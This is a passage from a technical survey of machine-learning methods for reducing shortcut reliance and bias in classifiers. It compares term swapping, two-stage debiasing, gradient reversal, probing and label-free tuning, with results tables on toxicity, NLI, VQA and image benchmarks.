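Garg and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. These two sentences should have the same label. But "That's so gay" is often an insult and "That's so straight" usually isn't, so swapping the term and keeping the original label would produce a mislabeled example.

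They propose a method that can use swaps without adding labelled copies. In logit pairing, training adds a penalty

λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where g is the classifier's logit for "toxic", x is the original comment, x′ is a swapped version and λ sets the strength. Probabilities of 98% and 2% correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty in the example is 7.8λ. It falls to zero when the two predictions are equal.

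One version applies the penalty only to comments labeled non-toxic, to avoid forcing equal predictions on pairs like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". A harmless comment usually stays harmless when it mentions a different group, but a toxic comment may depend on a stereotype about one group. The rule is approximate, because some substitutions turn a harmless comment into an insult.

Garg and colleagues also tried replacing every identity term with the same placeholder. This guarantees equal predictions for single-word swaps, but the classifier can no longer distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight". They report that both the placeholder and logit pairing made predictions more consistent without harming accuracy.

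### Rewriting with language models

A language model can make changes that a word list can't describe. For example, it could rewrite the whole sentence "Christians go to church", or reduce the word overlap between two sentences while preserving the label. Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 method uses edits that reduce overlap to test classifiers, and similar edits could serve as training examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) combines counterfactuals written by a language model with balanced sampling.

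The main difficulty is still that the original label may not fit the changed comment. A language model can change more of the text than a word list can, so it can also change the meaning unintentionally. A second model can catch some of these errors, but it may have the same biases as the first about which comments are offensive.

### Swapping and two-stage debiasing on toxic comments

Suppose a toxicity classifier has learned to treat "gay" as evidence of toxicity. In the extreme case, all 100 training comments with "gay" are toxic and all 100 with "straight" are harmless. A biased model that uses these words classifies all 200 correctly. JTT then has no misclassified comments to repeat, and in a product of experts the second model receives almost no gradient. Adding copies with the words swapped creates the missing bias-conflicting examples, so that each word appears in 100 toxic and 100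 harmless comments.

Now suppose that 20 comments with "gay" are harmless, but nobody has noticed that the word is a shortcut. Swapping does nothing if the word isn't on the list. A biased model may misclassify the 20 comments, and its errors can then guide the debiased model without anyone identifying the word. Methods such as Cai et al.'s automatic word discovery could also supply the missing word.

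Swapping can also leave part of a shortcut in place even when all of the shortcut's words are on the list. In CivilComments, comments that mention an identity are about twice as likely to be toxic as the others. Exchanging one identity for another can't change this, because the new comment still mentions an identity. The classifier can still learn that any mention of identity suggests toxicity. Removing this correlation requires other data, such as the harmless Wikipedia passages containing identity terms that Klu and Sethi added in another of their tests.

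Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested two-stage debiasing on 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic. They used Clark et al.'s learned weight with a biased model that counts words from a list. They also tried two ways of cutting the training data to a third. AFLite discards examples that most of a set of simple classifiers label correctly. The other method keeps the examples where a model has the lowest average confidence in the correct label during training.

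The table shows how often RoBERTa wrongly flagged harmless tweets that contained a neutral identity term, such as "gay" or "Muslim", or a swear word.

| | Accuracy | False alarms, identity terms | False alarms, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Learned weight, biased model counts swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 43.7% |
| Learned weight, biased model counts all listed words | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% |
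| Random third of the data | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| Third selected by AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 68.0% |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |

The learned weight greatly reduced false alarms for swear words but not for identity terms, and it lowered accuracy by about four points. Some of the drop in accuracy is expected because swear words are often real evidence of toxicity. Keeping the low-confidence examples worked better for identity terms and didn't reduce accuracy.

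Zhou and colleagues could not use a biased model based only on neutral identity terms, because its accuracy was just 63%, about the same as always guessing "non-toxic". Only 4.4% of the training tweets contain these terms, so the model had no information for classifying the rest. A shortcut can therefore be too rare to support a useful biased model and still affect the people it concerns. Swapping can edit a rare term as easily as a common one, so it doesn't have this problem.

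None of these toxicity studies compares term swapping with two-stage debiasing on the same data, so they don't show which method is better. Zhou and colleagues did not test swapping. They object that replacing a minority group with a majority group changes a tweet's meaning too much to assume the label still applies. Park and colleagues used an earlier release of the same collection of tweets, but found little gender bias in it and tried swapping only on their other dataset.

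Zhou and colleagues tested a language model's rewrites on a different shortcut, dialect. Classifiers flag tweets in African American English too often, partly because the people who labelled the training data made the same mistake. The researchers asked GPT-3 to rewrite such tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its rewrite harmless, they changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

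Training on the corrected labels lowered the false alarm rate for tweets in African American English from 16.8% to 12.7%. The learned weight lowered it to 16.1%, using a biased model whose only input was the estimated dialect. Among users who had stated their race, the gap between the shares of Black and white users' tweets that were flagged fell from 5.4 points to 3.7 with the corrected labels and to 5.1 with the learned weight. Term swapping would have copied the original labels, including the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues still advise against using GPT-3's rewrites in practice, because its training data probably contained little African American English and it can produce toxic text itself.

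## Comparison with adversarial training by gradient reversal

Gradient reversal also trains one predictor to find the shortcut and another to do the task, but the two share an encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into an internal representation. Training changes the encoder so that the shortcut becomes hard to predict from this representation.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced gradient reversal for a related problem. The training data were labelled images from one source, such as computer-generated pictures, and unlabelled images from another, such as photographs. The goal was to learn features with similar distributions in both sources, so that a classifier trained on the first would work on the second.

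### The architecture

The network has three parts:

- The encoder, with parameters θ_f, computes the representation.
- The task head, with parameters θ_y, predicts the label from the representation.
- The shortcut head, with parameters θ_s, predicts the shortcut feature from the same representation. In Ganin and Lempitsky's version, it predicted which source an image came from.

A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the shortcut head. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. With L_y for the loss of the task head and L_s for the loss of the shortcut head, training looks for a solution to

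min over θ_f, θ_y and max over θ_s of { L_y − λ L_s }.

The shortcut head maximises this expression by making its own loss small, while the encoder minimises it by making the shortcut head's loss large. One training step with learning rate μ is

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_s ← θ_s − μ ∂L_s/∂θ_s

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_s/∂θ_f).

Gradient reversal differs from training a network on two tasks at once only in the minus sign before λ. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to represent the shortcut as clearly as possible.

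### One training step on a waterbird

Suppose the encoder represents each Waterbirds picture with two numbers, g and h. The number g is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and h is 1 for a land background and −1 for a water background. The task head computes the log-odds of "waterbird" as g − 2h, so it relies mostly on the background. The shortcut head computes the log-odds of "land" as 2h.

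For a waterbird over land, the task head gives "waterbird" a probability of 27%, and the shortcut head gives "land" 88%. The task loss pushes h down with a strength of 0.73 × 2 = 1.46, because a weaker land signal would raise the probability of "waterbird". The shortcut head's loss would normally push h up with a strength of 0.12 × 2 = 0.24. With λ = 1, the reversal layer turns this into a downward push of 0.24. Training still adjusts the shortcut head's own parameters to recognise land better.

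In this example the task loss would have weakened the background signal anyway. Reversal matters more for the 3,498 landbirds over land, where the background supports the correct answer. For these pictures, the task loss pushes h up with a strength of 0.09, but the reversed gradient pushes it down with a strength of 0.24. If h reaches zero for every picture, the shortcut head can only guess, and the task head can use only the bird.

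### Dogs, cats and faces

*Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) used gradient reversal against shortcuts, and added a loss term that pushes the shortcut head's predictions towards maximum uncertainty. In one experiment, the training set contained only bright dogs and dark cats, or only dark dogs and bright cats. The table shows accuracy on the opposite combination and on a test set without the colour restriction.

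| | Bright dogs, dark cats: opposite | Unrestricted | Dark dogs, bright cats: opposite | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| Greyscale images | 83.7% | 94.8% | 71.9% | 86.9% |
| Gradient reversal alone | 83.6% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 90.1% |
| Reversal with uncertainty term | 90.3% | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.8% |

These training sets contain no bias-conflicting examples, so JTT would have no useful examples to repeat. Gradient reversal can still work because somebody has specified that colour is the shortcut. The colours didn't need to be labelled by hand here, since a program can read them from the image.

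The gains were smaller for faces. When all the women in the training set were under 30 and all the men were 40 or older, accuracy at recognising the gender of older women and younger men rose from 59.9% to 68.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the visible signs of age and gender are related, so removing one also removes some of the other.

### Removing information or correcting its use

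Gradient reversal is meant to produce a representation z that contains no information about the shortcut s, so that p(s | z) = p(s). Two-stage debiasing leaves s in the representation and is meant to keep the model from relying on the correlation between s and the label in the training data.

Removing all shortcut information from the encoder conflicts with the task whenever the shortcut and label are correlated. For example, if a perfect Waterbirds encoder represented only the bird, a shortcut head could still predict the background with 95% accuracy, because 95% of the birds are on their usual background. Always guessing "land" would give 74%. To reduce the shortcut head's accuracy to 74%, the encoder would have to discard information about the bird. Training the shortcut head on data with balanced groups avoids this conflict, but it requires enough examples where the shortcut and label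 disagree.

Even with balanced data, the task may need the shortcut feature itself. Natural language inference, for example, needs information about word overlap. Clark and colleagues say they took their approach partly because the features they deal with are essential to the task, so a model can't simply ignore them.

Gradient reversal can also remove information that a model needs to answer questions about images. A model may learn that the answer to "How many" is usually 2, but it also needs those words to know that the answer is a number. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) reports errors of this kind after gradient reversal. One model answered "beach" to a question about which animal was in the picture. Another error was on a question that required knowing that mustard is yellow.

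### Questions with shifted answers

The most direct comparison of the two approaches uses VQA-CP v2, a challenge dataset for visual question answering. Its creators sorted questions into 65 types by their first few words, then divided them between training and test sets so that the common answers to each type differ between the two. The most common answer to "What sport" questions, for example, is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

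Clark and colleagues used a biased model that saw only the question type, not the rest of the question or the image. It learned which answers are common for each type, such as "What color is the". They compared their methods with two that use gradient reversal, one by Grand and Belinkov and an earlier one by Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee. In both, the extra head is trained to predict the answer from the question's representation, so no separate shortcut labels are needed.

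| | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% |
| Product of experts | 39.9% |
| Weighting by the biased model's errors | 40.1% |
| Gradient reversal, Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 41.2% |
| Gradient reversal, Grand and Belinkov | 42.3% |
| Learned weight | 48.7% |
| Learned weight with entropy penalty | 52.1% |

Only the versions with a learned weight did better than gradient reversal. The plain product and the example weights did worse, so the result doesn't show that two-stage debiasing is better in general.

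The learned weight seems to help because question types differ in how well they predict the answer. The weight had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the biased model's expected accuracy. It was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the correct answer was the usual 2, and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the correct answer was 17.

The 52.1% is optimistic, because Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the entropy penalty on the test set. Grand and Belinkov also chose their settings on the test set. The learned weight without the penalty, which has no such setting, still beats gradient reversal by 6.4 points. However, the scores for gradient reversal match earlier published figures, and Grand and Belinkov used a different implementation of the main model. Gradient reversal gained 3.5 points over their baseline of 38.8%, while the learned weight gained 9.5 points over its own baseline.

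Grand and Belinkov's more detailed results show where gradient reversal helps and where it hurts. The last column shows results on held-out questions whose answers have the same distribution as in training.

| | Yes/no | Numbers | Other | All shifted questions | Unshifted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7% | 12.2% | 44.6% | 38.8% | 67.8% |
| Reversal from the start | 59.3% | 14.0% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 50.6% |
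| Reversal phased in | 59.7% | 14.8% | 40.8% | 42.3% | 56.9% |

Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions. Accuracy on "other" questions fell, which fits the examples in which the model lost useful information about the question. Delaying reversal for 2,000 training steps and phasing it in over the next 4,000 reduced the damage, probably because the encoder had time to learn useful features first.

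A model can also gain accuracy on this test without learning to use the image better. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) points out that an answer that is common for a question type in training tends to be rare in the test set, and vice versa, so a model can score higher by preferring answers that were rare in training. On some question types, a method that chose answers at random beat the best published results. Clark and colleagues' biased model uses the same question types that the test's creators used to divide the data, which makes it especially well suited to this test. Its ten-point lead over gradient reversal may therefore be much smaller for shortcuts that match the test's design less closely.

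Clark and colleagues couldn't repeat the comparison on their other datasets. Both gradient reversal methods assume that the shortcut is in one part of the input, such as the question, whereas word overlap is a relation between two parts.

### Information that survives gradient reversal

Even if the shortcut head performs no better than chance, the representation may still encode the shortcut. To check, researchers freeze the encoder after training and train a new classifier to predict the shortcut from its representations.

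Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and used gradient reversal to remove information about the tweeter's race, gender or age. They estimated race from dialect, and balanced the data so that guessing any attribute would give 50% accuracy. During training, the extra head's accuracy stayed close to 50%. The table shows the accuracy of a new classifier with the same design as that head.

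| Task | Attribute | Without gradient reversal | With gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Gradient reversal removed some of the information, but little of it for gender and age. For sentiment and race, Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier reached 59.7% on tweets that the encoder hadn't seen in training.

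They tried to remove more of the information. Using five extra heads at once lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten heads the network couldn't learn the main task. Raising λ to 5 also left sentiment accuracy at 50%. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed all the information.

One likely reason is that the encoder changes while the extra head is learning. The encoder is trained only to make the head's current version fail, whereas a classifier trained afterwards learns from a fixed representation. Rare words may also contribute. The tweets that new classifiers consistently assigned to the correct group contained rarer words, and training had updated the representations of those words less often.

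The training objective can also favor an encoder that keeps part of the shortcut feature over one that removes it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyzes this failure in cases where the shortcut and the label agree on examples near the decision boundary. In these cases, the encoder can use the part it keeps to separate the classes more clearly, without improving the extra head's accuracy.

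*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) reports the same weakness on SNLI. An extra head predicted the label from the hypothesis alone. Accuracy on the normal test set fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%, and the extra head did badly, as intended. But a new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis representations did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model.

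A hypothesis-only classifier reached 63.3% accuracy even when the encoder had random weights, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Much of the information was therefore already in the pretrained word vectors, which Belinkov and colleagues didn't update during training. They also replaced some premises with random ones and reversed the gradient on those pairs. This removed more of the information from the hypothesis representations, but accuracy fell to 78.3% on the normal test set and from 68.0% to 55.6% on a harder subset.

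### Two-stage debiasing makes the shortcut easier to extract

Two-stage debiasing doesn't aim to remove the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov found that models that relied on the shortcut less represented it more clearly, though one might expect the reverse.

They froze BERT models trained on natural language inference, then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise shortcut features from the models' representations. One probe was trained to detect whether all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. They used equal numbers of premise-hypothesis pairs with and without the feature.

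Accuracy alone can be misleading, because a probe may need many examples to find information that is present but hard to use. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression. They trained the probe on growing portions of the data and counted the bits needed to encode each new portion's labels using the probe's predictions. Compression is the number of bits needed without the probe divided by the number needed with it. For 1,000 yes/no labels, a compression of 3.2 means about 313 bits instead of 1,000, and 4.8 means about 208.

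The table shows results for word overlap on MNLI. The last column gives accuracy on the HANS pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order and the overlap rule gives the wrong label. The weighting method multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the biased model's probability for the correct label. Both the weighting method and the product of experts used TinyBERT as the biased model, while the lowered-confidence method used a model trained on a small sample.

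| | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary training on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Lowered confidence | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Weighting | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Ordinary training made word overlap easier to extract, and every debiasing method made it even easier. Increasing γ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, also increased compression.

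Mendelson and Belinkov measured the correlation between robustness and compression across models for seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Six were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation on MNLI, at −0.26, where some methods made negation easier to extract without improving accuracy on the harder test examples. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the individual values are uncertain. On SNLI, the lowered-confidence method and one version of the weighting method with TinyBERT also went against the positive trend. They made overlap slightly harder to extract but still improved accuracy on HANS.

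The increase seems fairly specific to the shortcut. In the MNLI models, debiasing made little difference to the probing results for nine other linguistic properties, such as verb tense.

A likely explanation is that the second model has to recognise the shortcut to correct for it. If the biased model predicts entailment for every pair with high word overlap, the second model can reduce its loss by lowering its own probability of entailment for those pairs, which requires detecting the overlap. In an extreme case, Clark and colleagues' "Dependent" test, the second model learned to avoid the label named by the opening symbol.

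### What this means for robustness and fairness

Robustness depends on the model's predictions on new data, so information about the shortcut in the representation isn't necessarily a fault. For example, Mendelson and Belinkov note that information about negation may help a model generalise.

The success of retraining only the last layer supports this view. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which introduced deep feature reweighting, found that ordinary networks learn both the real features and the shortcut, in some cases even when the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting can therefore make the predictions robust while leaving the shortcut in the representation. However, according to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the real features well only if they are much less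 noisy than the shortcut.

Fairness is harder to achieve if other people will reuse the representation. If a company debiases a model for one task and another team later trains a new last layer on it, that layer can start using the information again.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested this with a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men that the model classified correctly. They then calculated how strongly these gaps correlated with the share of women in each occupation. They debiased the training data instead of using a biased model, then froze the encoder and retrained the classification layer.

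| Training data | Compression for gender | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers by discarding examples | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers by repeating examples | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding examples greatly reduced the bias, but most of it came back with a new classification layer. Removing gendered words made gender much harder to extract, yet the correlation hardly fell, perhaps because other words still indicated gender. A fairness test therefore needs to check both the predictions and what a new classifier can recover.

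Term swapping was more robust in the same study. In coreference resolution, it reduced the F1 gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them from 6.6 points to 2.3. After retraining, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the model without debiasing. Swapping also made gender harder to extract.

Mendelson and Belinkov call their finding potentially alarming for social bias, but they tested only word overlap and negation. Their experiments don't show whether two-stage debiasing also makes gender or race easier to extract.

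### Using a biased model to change the representation

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) responded to this finding in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* with a method that uses a biased model to reduce the shortcut information in the representation. The method combines the usual classification loss with contrastive learning, which moves the representations of chosen pairs of examples closer together or further apart.

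TinyBERT serves as the biased model and helps choose which examples to pull together and which to push apart. The method draws each training example closer to examples with the same label that TinyBERT confidently misclassifies, preferring those least similar to the original. It also pushes away an example with a different label whose TinyBERT encoding is most similar to the original's. Two sentence pairs with high word overlap but different labels therefore move apart, which makes overlap less useful for describing either of them.

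The table compares this method with three forms of two-stage debiasing. All use the same biased model.

| | Probe accuracy for overlap | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.8% | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| Weighting | 90.4% | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Product of experts | 92.4% | 81.6% | 67.3% |
| Lowered confidence | 93.3% | 84.2% | 64.9% |
| Contrastive method | 85.4% | 84.2% | 68.3% |

The results for the older methods match Mendelson and Belinkov's finding. The contrastive method was the only one that made overlap harder to extract, and it also kept its accuracy on MNLI. It beat the product of experts on HANS by about one point, which is no larger than the variation between runs.

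The biased model accounts for much of the improvement. When Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs without it, accuracy on HANS was 63.2%. But a probe still detected overlap 85.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the method reduced the information about overlap only slightly. This is probably desirable for natural language inference, but it would leave most of the problem in place for a protected attribute such as race.

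## Tuning and testing when the shortcut is unknown

Many of the methods described so far train without group labels, but all of them have settings that someone must choose. For JTT, these include how long the first model trains, how many times its errors are repeated, the learning rate and the strength of the L2 penalty. Engineers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples left out of training. If the shortcut also works on the validation set, average accuracy favours models that use it.

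### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters. In their main experiments, they chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for that set. They then chose the settings again by average accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
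|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training tuned for the worst group. That baseline reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker L2 penalty, which let the network memorise the exceptions, so giving them extra weight no longer had any effect. JTT is also sensitive to how long its first model trains. On Waterbirds, it did well with 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

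A claim that a method needs no group labels often applies only to the training set. Someone still has to know the shortcut to annotate the validation set with group labels.

The annotated set can be small. Liu and colleagues cut the validation sets to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of their size. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was then 84.0%, 86.9% and 76.0%, compared with 86.7% for the full set of 1,199 images. On CelebA it never fell below 81.1%, even with only 993 images. (The paper's caption places the drop on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.)

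A twentieth of the Waterbirds set is about 60 images, of which probably six or seven show waterbirds against a land background. A single image changes the measured accuracy for that group by about 15 points. But the smallest CelebA sample would contain only eight or nine blond men, so luck may have contributed to the good result there.

### Worst-class accuracy

One simple rule is to choose the settings with the highest worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever class the model classifies least accurately. This requires no group labels. Asaad and colleagues used this rule for GERNE, their method that can make exceptions outnumber bias-aligned examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The figures for ordinary training come from an earlier benchmark study with the same set-up.

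| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GERNE, tuned with group labels | 90.2% | 86.3% | 71.0% |
| GERNE, tuned by worst class | 89.9% | 74.2% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary training, tuned by worst class | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |

Under this rule, GERNE lost almost nothing on Waterbirds, 12 points on CelebA, and its entire advantage on CivilComments. Asaad and colleagues attribute the difference between the two image datasets to their validation sets. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so errors on waterbirds over land noticeably lower the accuracy for waterbirds. In CelebA, about 94% of blond people are women, so a model that is right about 95% of blond women and 40% of blond men would still score about 92% on the blond class.

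The good result on Waterbirds thus depends on a validation set balanced using knowledge of the shortcut. Engineers who don't know the shortcut couldn't build one.

### Inferring groups from two halves of the data

Another solution is to infer groups for the validation set as well as the training set. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) do this with two biased models in *Discovering Environments with XRM*. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), has five steps.

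1. Split the training set at random into two halves and train one network on each half.
2. During training, have each network predict the labels of the half it doesn't train on. Where a prediction differs from the current label, replace the label with the prediction with a probability that depends on the network's confidence.
3. Repeat this with different settings and keep the pair of networks for which the most labels differ from the originals at the end.
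4. Mark every training and validation example that at least one of the two networks misclassifies. Each combination of label and mark forms a group.
5. Train and tune the final model with these groups in place of real ones, for example using group DRO.

With K classes and a confidence of p, the probability of replacing a label in step 2 is

(p − 1/K) × K/(K − 1).

Suppose one network has not trained on a picture of a waterbird over land and gives "landbird" a probability of 90%. With two classes, the picture's label then has an 80% chance of changing to "landbird". If it does, the other network, which does train on this picture, learns to classify it as a landbird and relies more on the background. The chance of a change is zero when the first network's confidence is 50%, so random mistakes early in training do little harm.

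Hu et al. also reinforce a biased model's early mistakes, but they do so by lowering the examples' weights. XRM doesn't need careful early stopping, because it checks each picture with a network that didn't train on it.

The selection rule in step 3 assumes that confident mistakes on unseen examples come from the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the share of changed labels correlated strongly with the final model's worst-group accuracy. The table compares group DRO's worst-group accuracy when its groups come from each of three sources.

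| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 66.6% |
| Groups inferred by XRM | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| Real group labels | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The inferred groups worked about as well as real ones here, but they don't suit every training method. When Pezeshki and colleagues cut the inferred groups to equal size instead of using group DRO, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6%, compared with 71.1% with real groups and 65.4% with classes of equal size.

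Pezeshki and colleagues also report results for the older two-stage methods without any group labels, even for tuning. JTT's worst-group accuracy is 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, somewhat better than the 62.5% and 40.6% in its own paper. Averaged over the four datasets, however, both JTT (58.9%) and Learning from Failure (56.9%) score worse than ordinary training with no debiasing (63.9%).

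### Inferring groups with self-supervised learning

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a single biased model for both training and validation. Their method, uLA, starts with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by learning to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture. To build the biased model, they freeze this network and fit a linear classifier to its features, using the class labels. A linear classifier has little capacity to memorise exceptions, so its errors remain informative.

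The debiased model starts from the same pretrained network. While training it, Tsirigotis and colleagues add

η log p(y | ŷ)

to the logit for each label y, where ŷ is the biased model's prediction, p(y | ŷ) is the estimated frequency of label y when the biased model predicts ŷ, and η sets the strength. This works like the logit correction of Liu, Zhang et al., except that the biased model is finished before the debiased model's training begins.

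To choose the settings, they group the validation examples by true label and the biased model's prediction, which gives K² groups for K classes. They then pick the model with the highest average accuracy over these groups or, for Waterbirds and CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy. A waterbird that the biased model classifies as a landbird counts as an exception, even though no one has annotated its background.

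uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. This is close to JTT on Waterbirds and better on CelebA, although JTT had group labels for tuning. The CelebA result varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. On Waterbirds, the researchers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to match earlier work.

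The biased model must suit tuning as well as training. On photographs with correlated image damage, the validation score had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on balanced test data. The correlation was 0.69 with a biased model trained entirely on class labels. Such a model may fit the training data completely, and the score then mostly measures ordinary accuracy.

### When exceptions are scarce in the validation set too

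Inferring groups does not create more exceptions to test on. Benchmark validation sets often contain plenty, but an engineer with little data may have only a handful. Delzer and Bender designed their 2026 reproducibility study around this situation. They used small image datasets, both synthetic and real, with a very strong shortcut that also held in the validation data. They tested five ways to correct a model:

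- Group DRO, which they applied to an already biased model.
- Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on groups of equal size.
- P-ClArC, which removes the shortcut's direction from the internal representation.
- RR-ClArC, which penalises the model for being sensitive to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which alters images until the model changes its prediction. A teacher, either a person or a reliable model, checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

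All of these except CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender ran them once with real labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heat maps of the image regions a model relies on. They described JTT but did not test it, so their results don't directly measure how well two-stage debiasing performs.

They found that the shortage of exceptions in the validation data made the choice of models and settings unreliable. This would affect JTT as well if engineers tuned it for worst-group accuracy. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p, its measured accuracy on n examples has a standard error of

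√(p(1 − p)/n).

At an accuracy of p = 80%, the standard error is 4 points with 100 examples and 18 points with five. An engineer with only five exceptions to the shortcut can't reliably distinguish settings that differ by 10 points. Comparing many settings makes this worse, because the top one may have scored best by chance.

SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and severe imbalance, so it did not solve the labelling problem. CFKD improved generalisation most consistently, though Bender also helped develop it. CFKD can be tuned without exceptions in the validation set by measuring how often the teacher agrees that an altered image's label has changed. But the teacher must be able to tell the real feature from the shortcut, and a human teacher has to check many images.

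### How the older methods rank now

Two recent papers show how hard these methods are to rank. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces D2CP, which uses a diffusion model to break images into concepts and a biased classifier to find the concepts that act as shortcuts. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCER, which uses real group labels to make a model's representation depend less on the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracies from both papers.

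| | Group labels used for | Waterbirds, D2CP paper | CelebA, D2CP paper | Waterbirds, SCER paper | CelebA, SCER paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | tuning | – | – | 69.1% | 62.6% |
| Learning from Failure | tuning | – | – | 75.2% | 53.0% |
| JTT | tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| uLA | nothing | 86.1% | 86.5% | – | – |
| XRM with group DRO | nothing | 88.1% | 89.1% | – | – |
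| GERNE | nothing | 89.9% | 74.2% | – | – |
| D2CP | possibly tuning | 90.8% | 91.8% | – | – |
| Group DRO | training and tuning | 86.5% | 88.3% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| SCER | training and tuning | – | – | 91.2% | 91.4% |

JTT scores well below the best methods in both papers, but its two Waterbirds scores differ by almost 15 points. Both scores come from earlier work. Zhao and colleagues copied most of their baselines from the original papers, while Park and colleagues took JTT's result from a 2023 benchmark study. In the SCER paper, JTT is only 3 points better than ordinary training on Waterbirds.

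The D2CP paper also lists JTT with XRM and uLA under "no group labels", although JTT used group labels for tuning. D2CP may have done so too, since Zhao and colleagues chose its final version by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. D2CP also uses a different type of network from most of the older methods. Differences of a few points between the newer methods therefore mean little.

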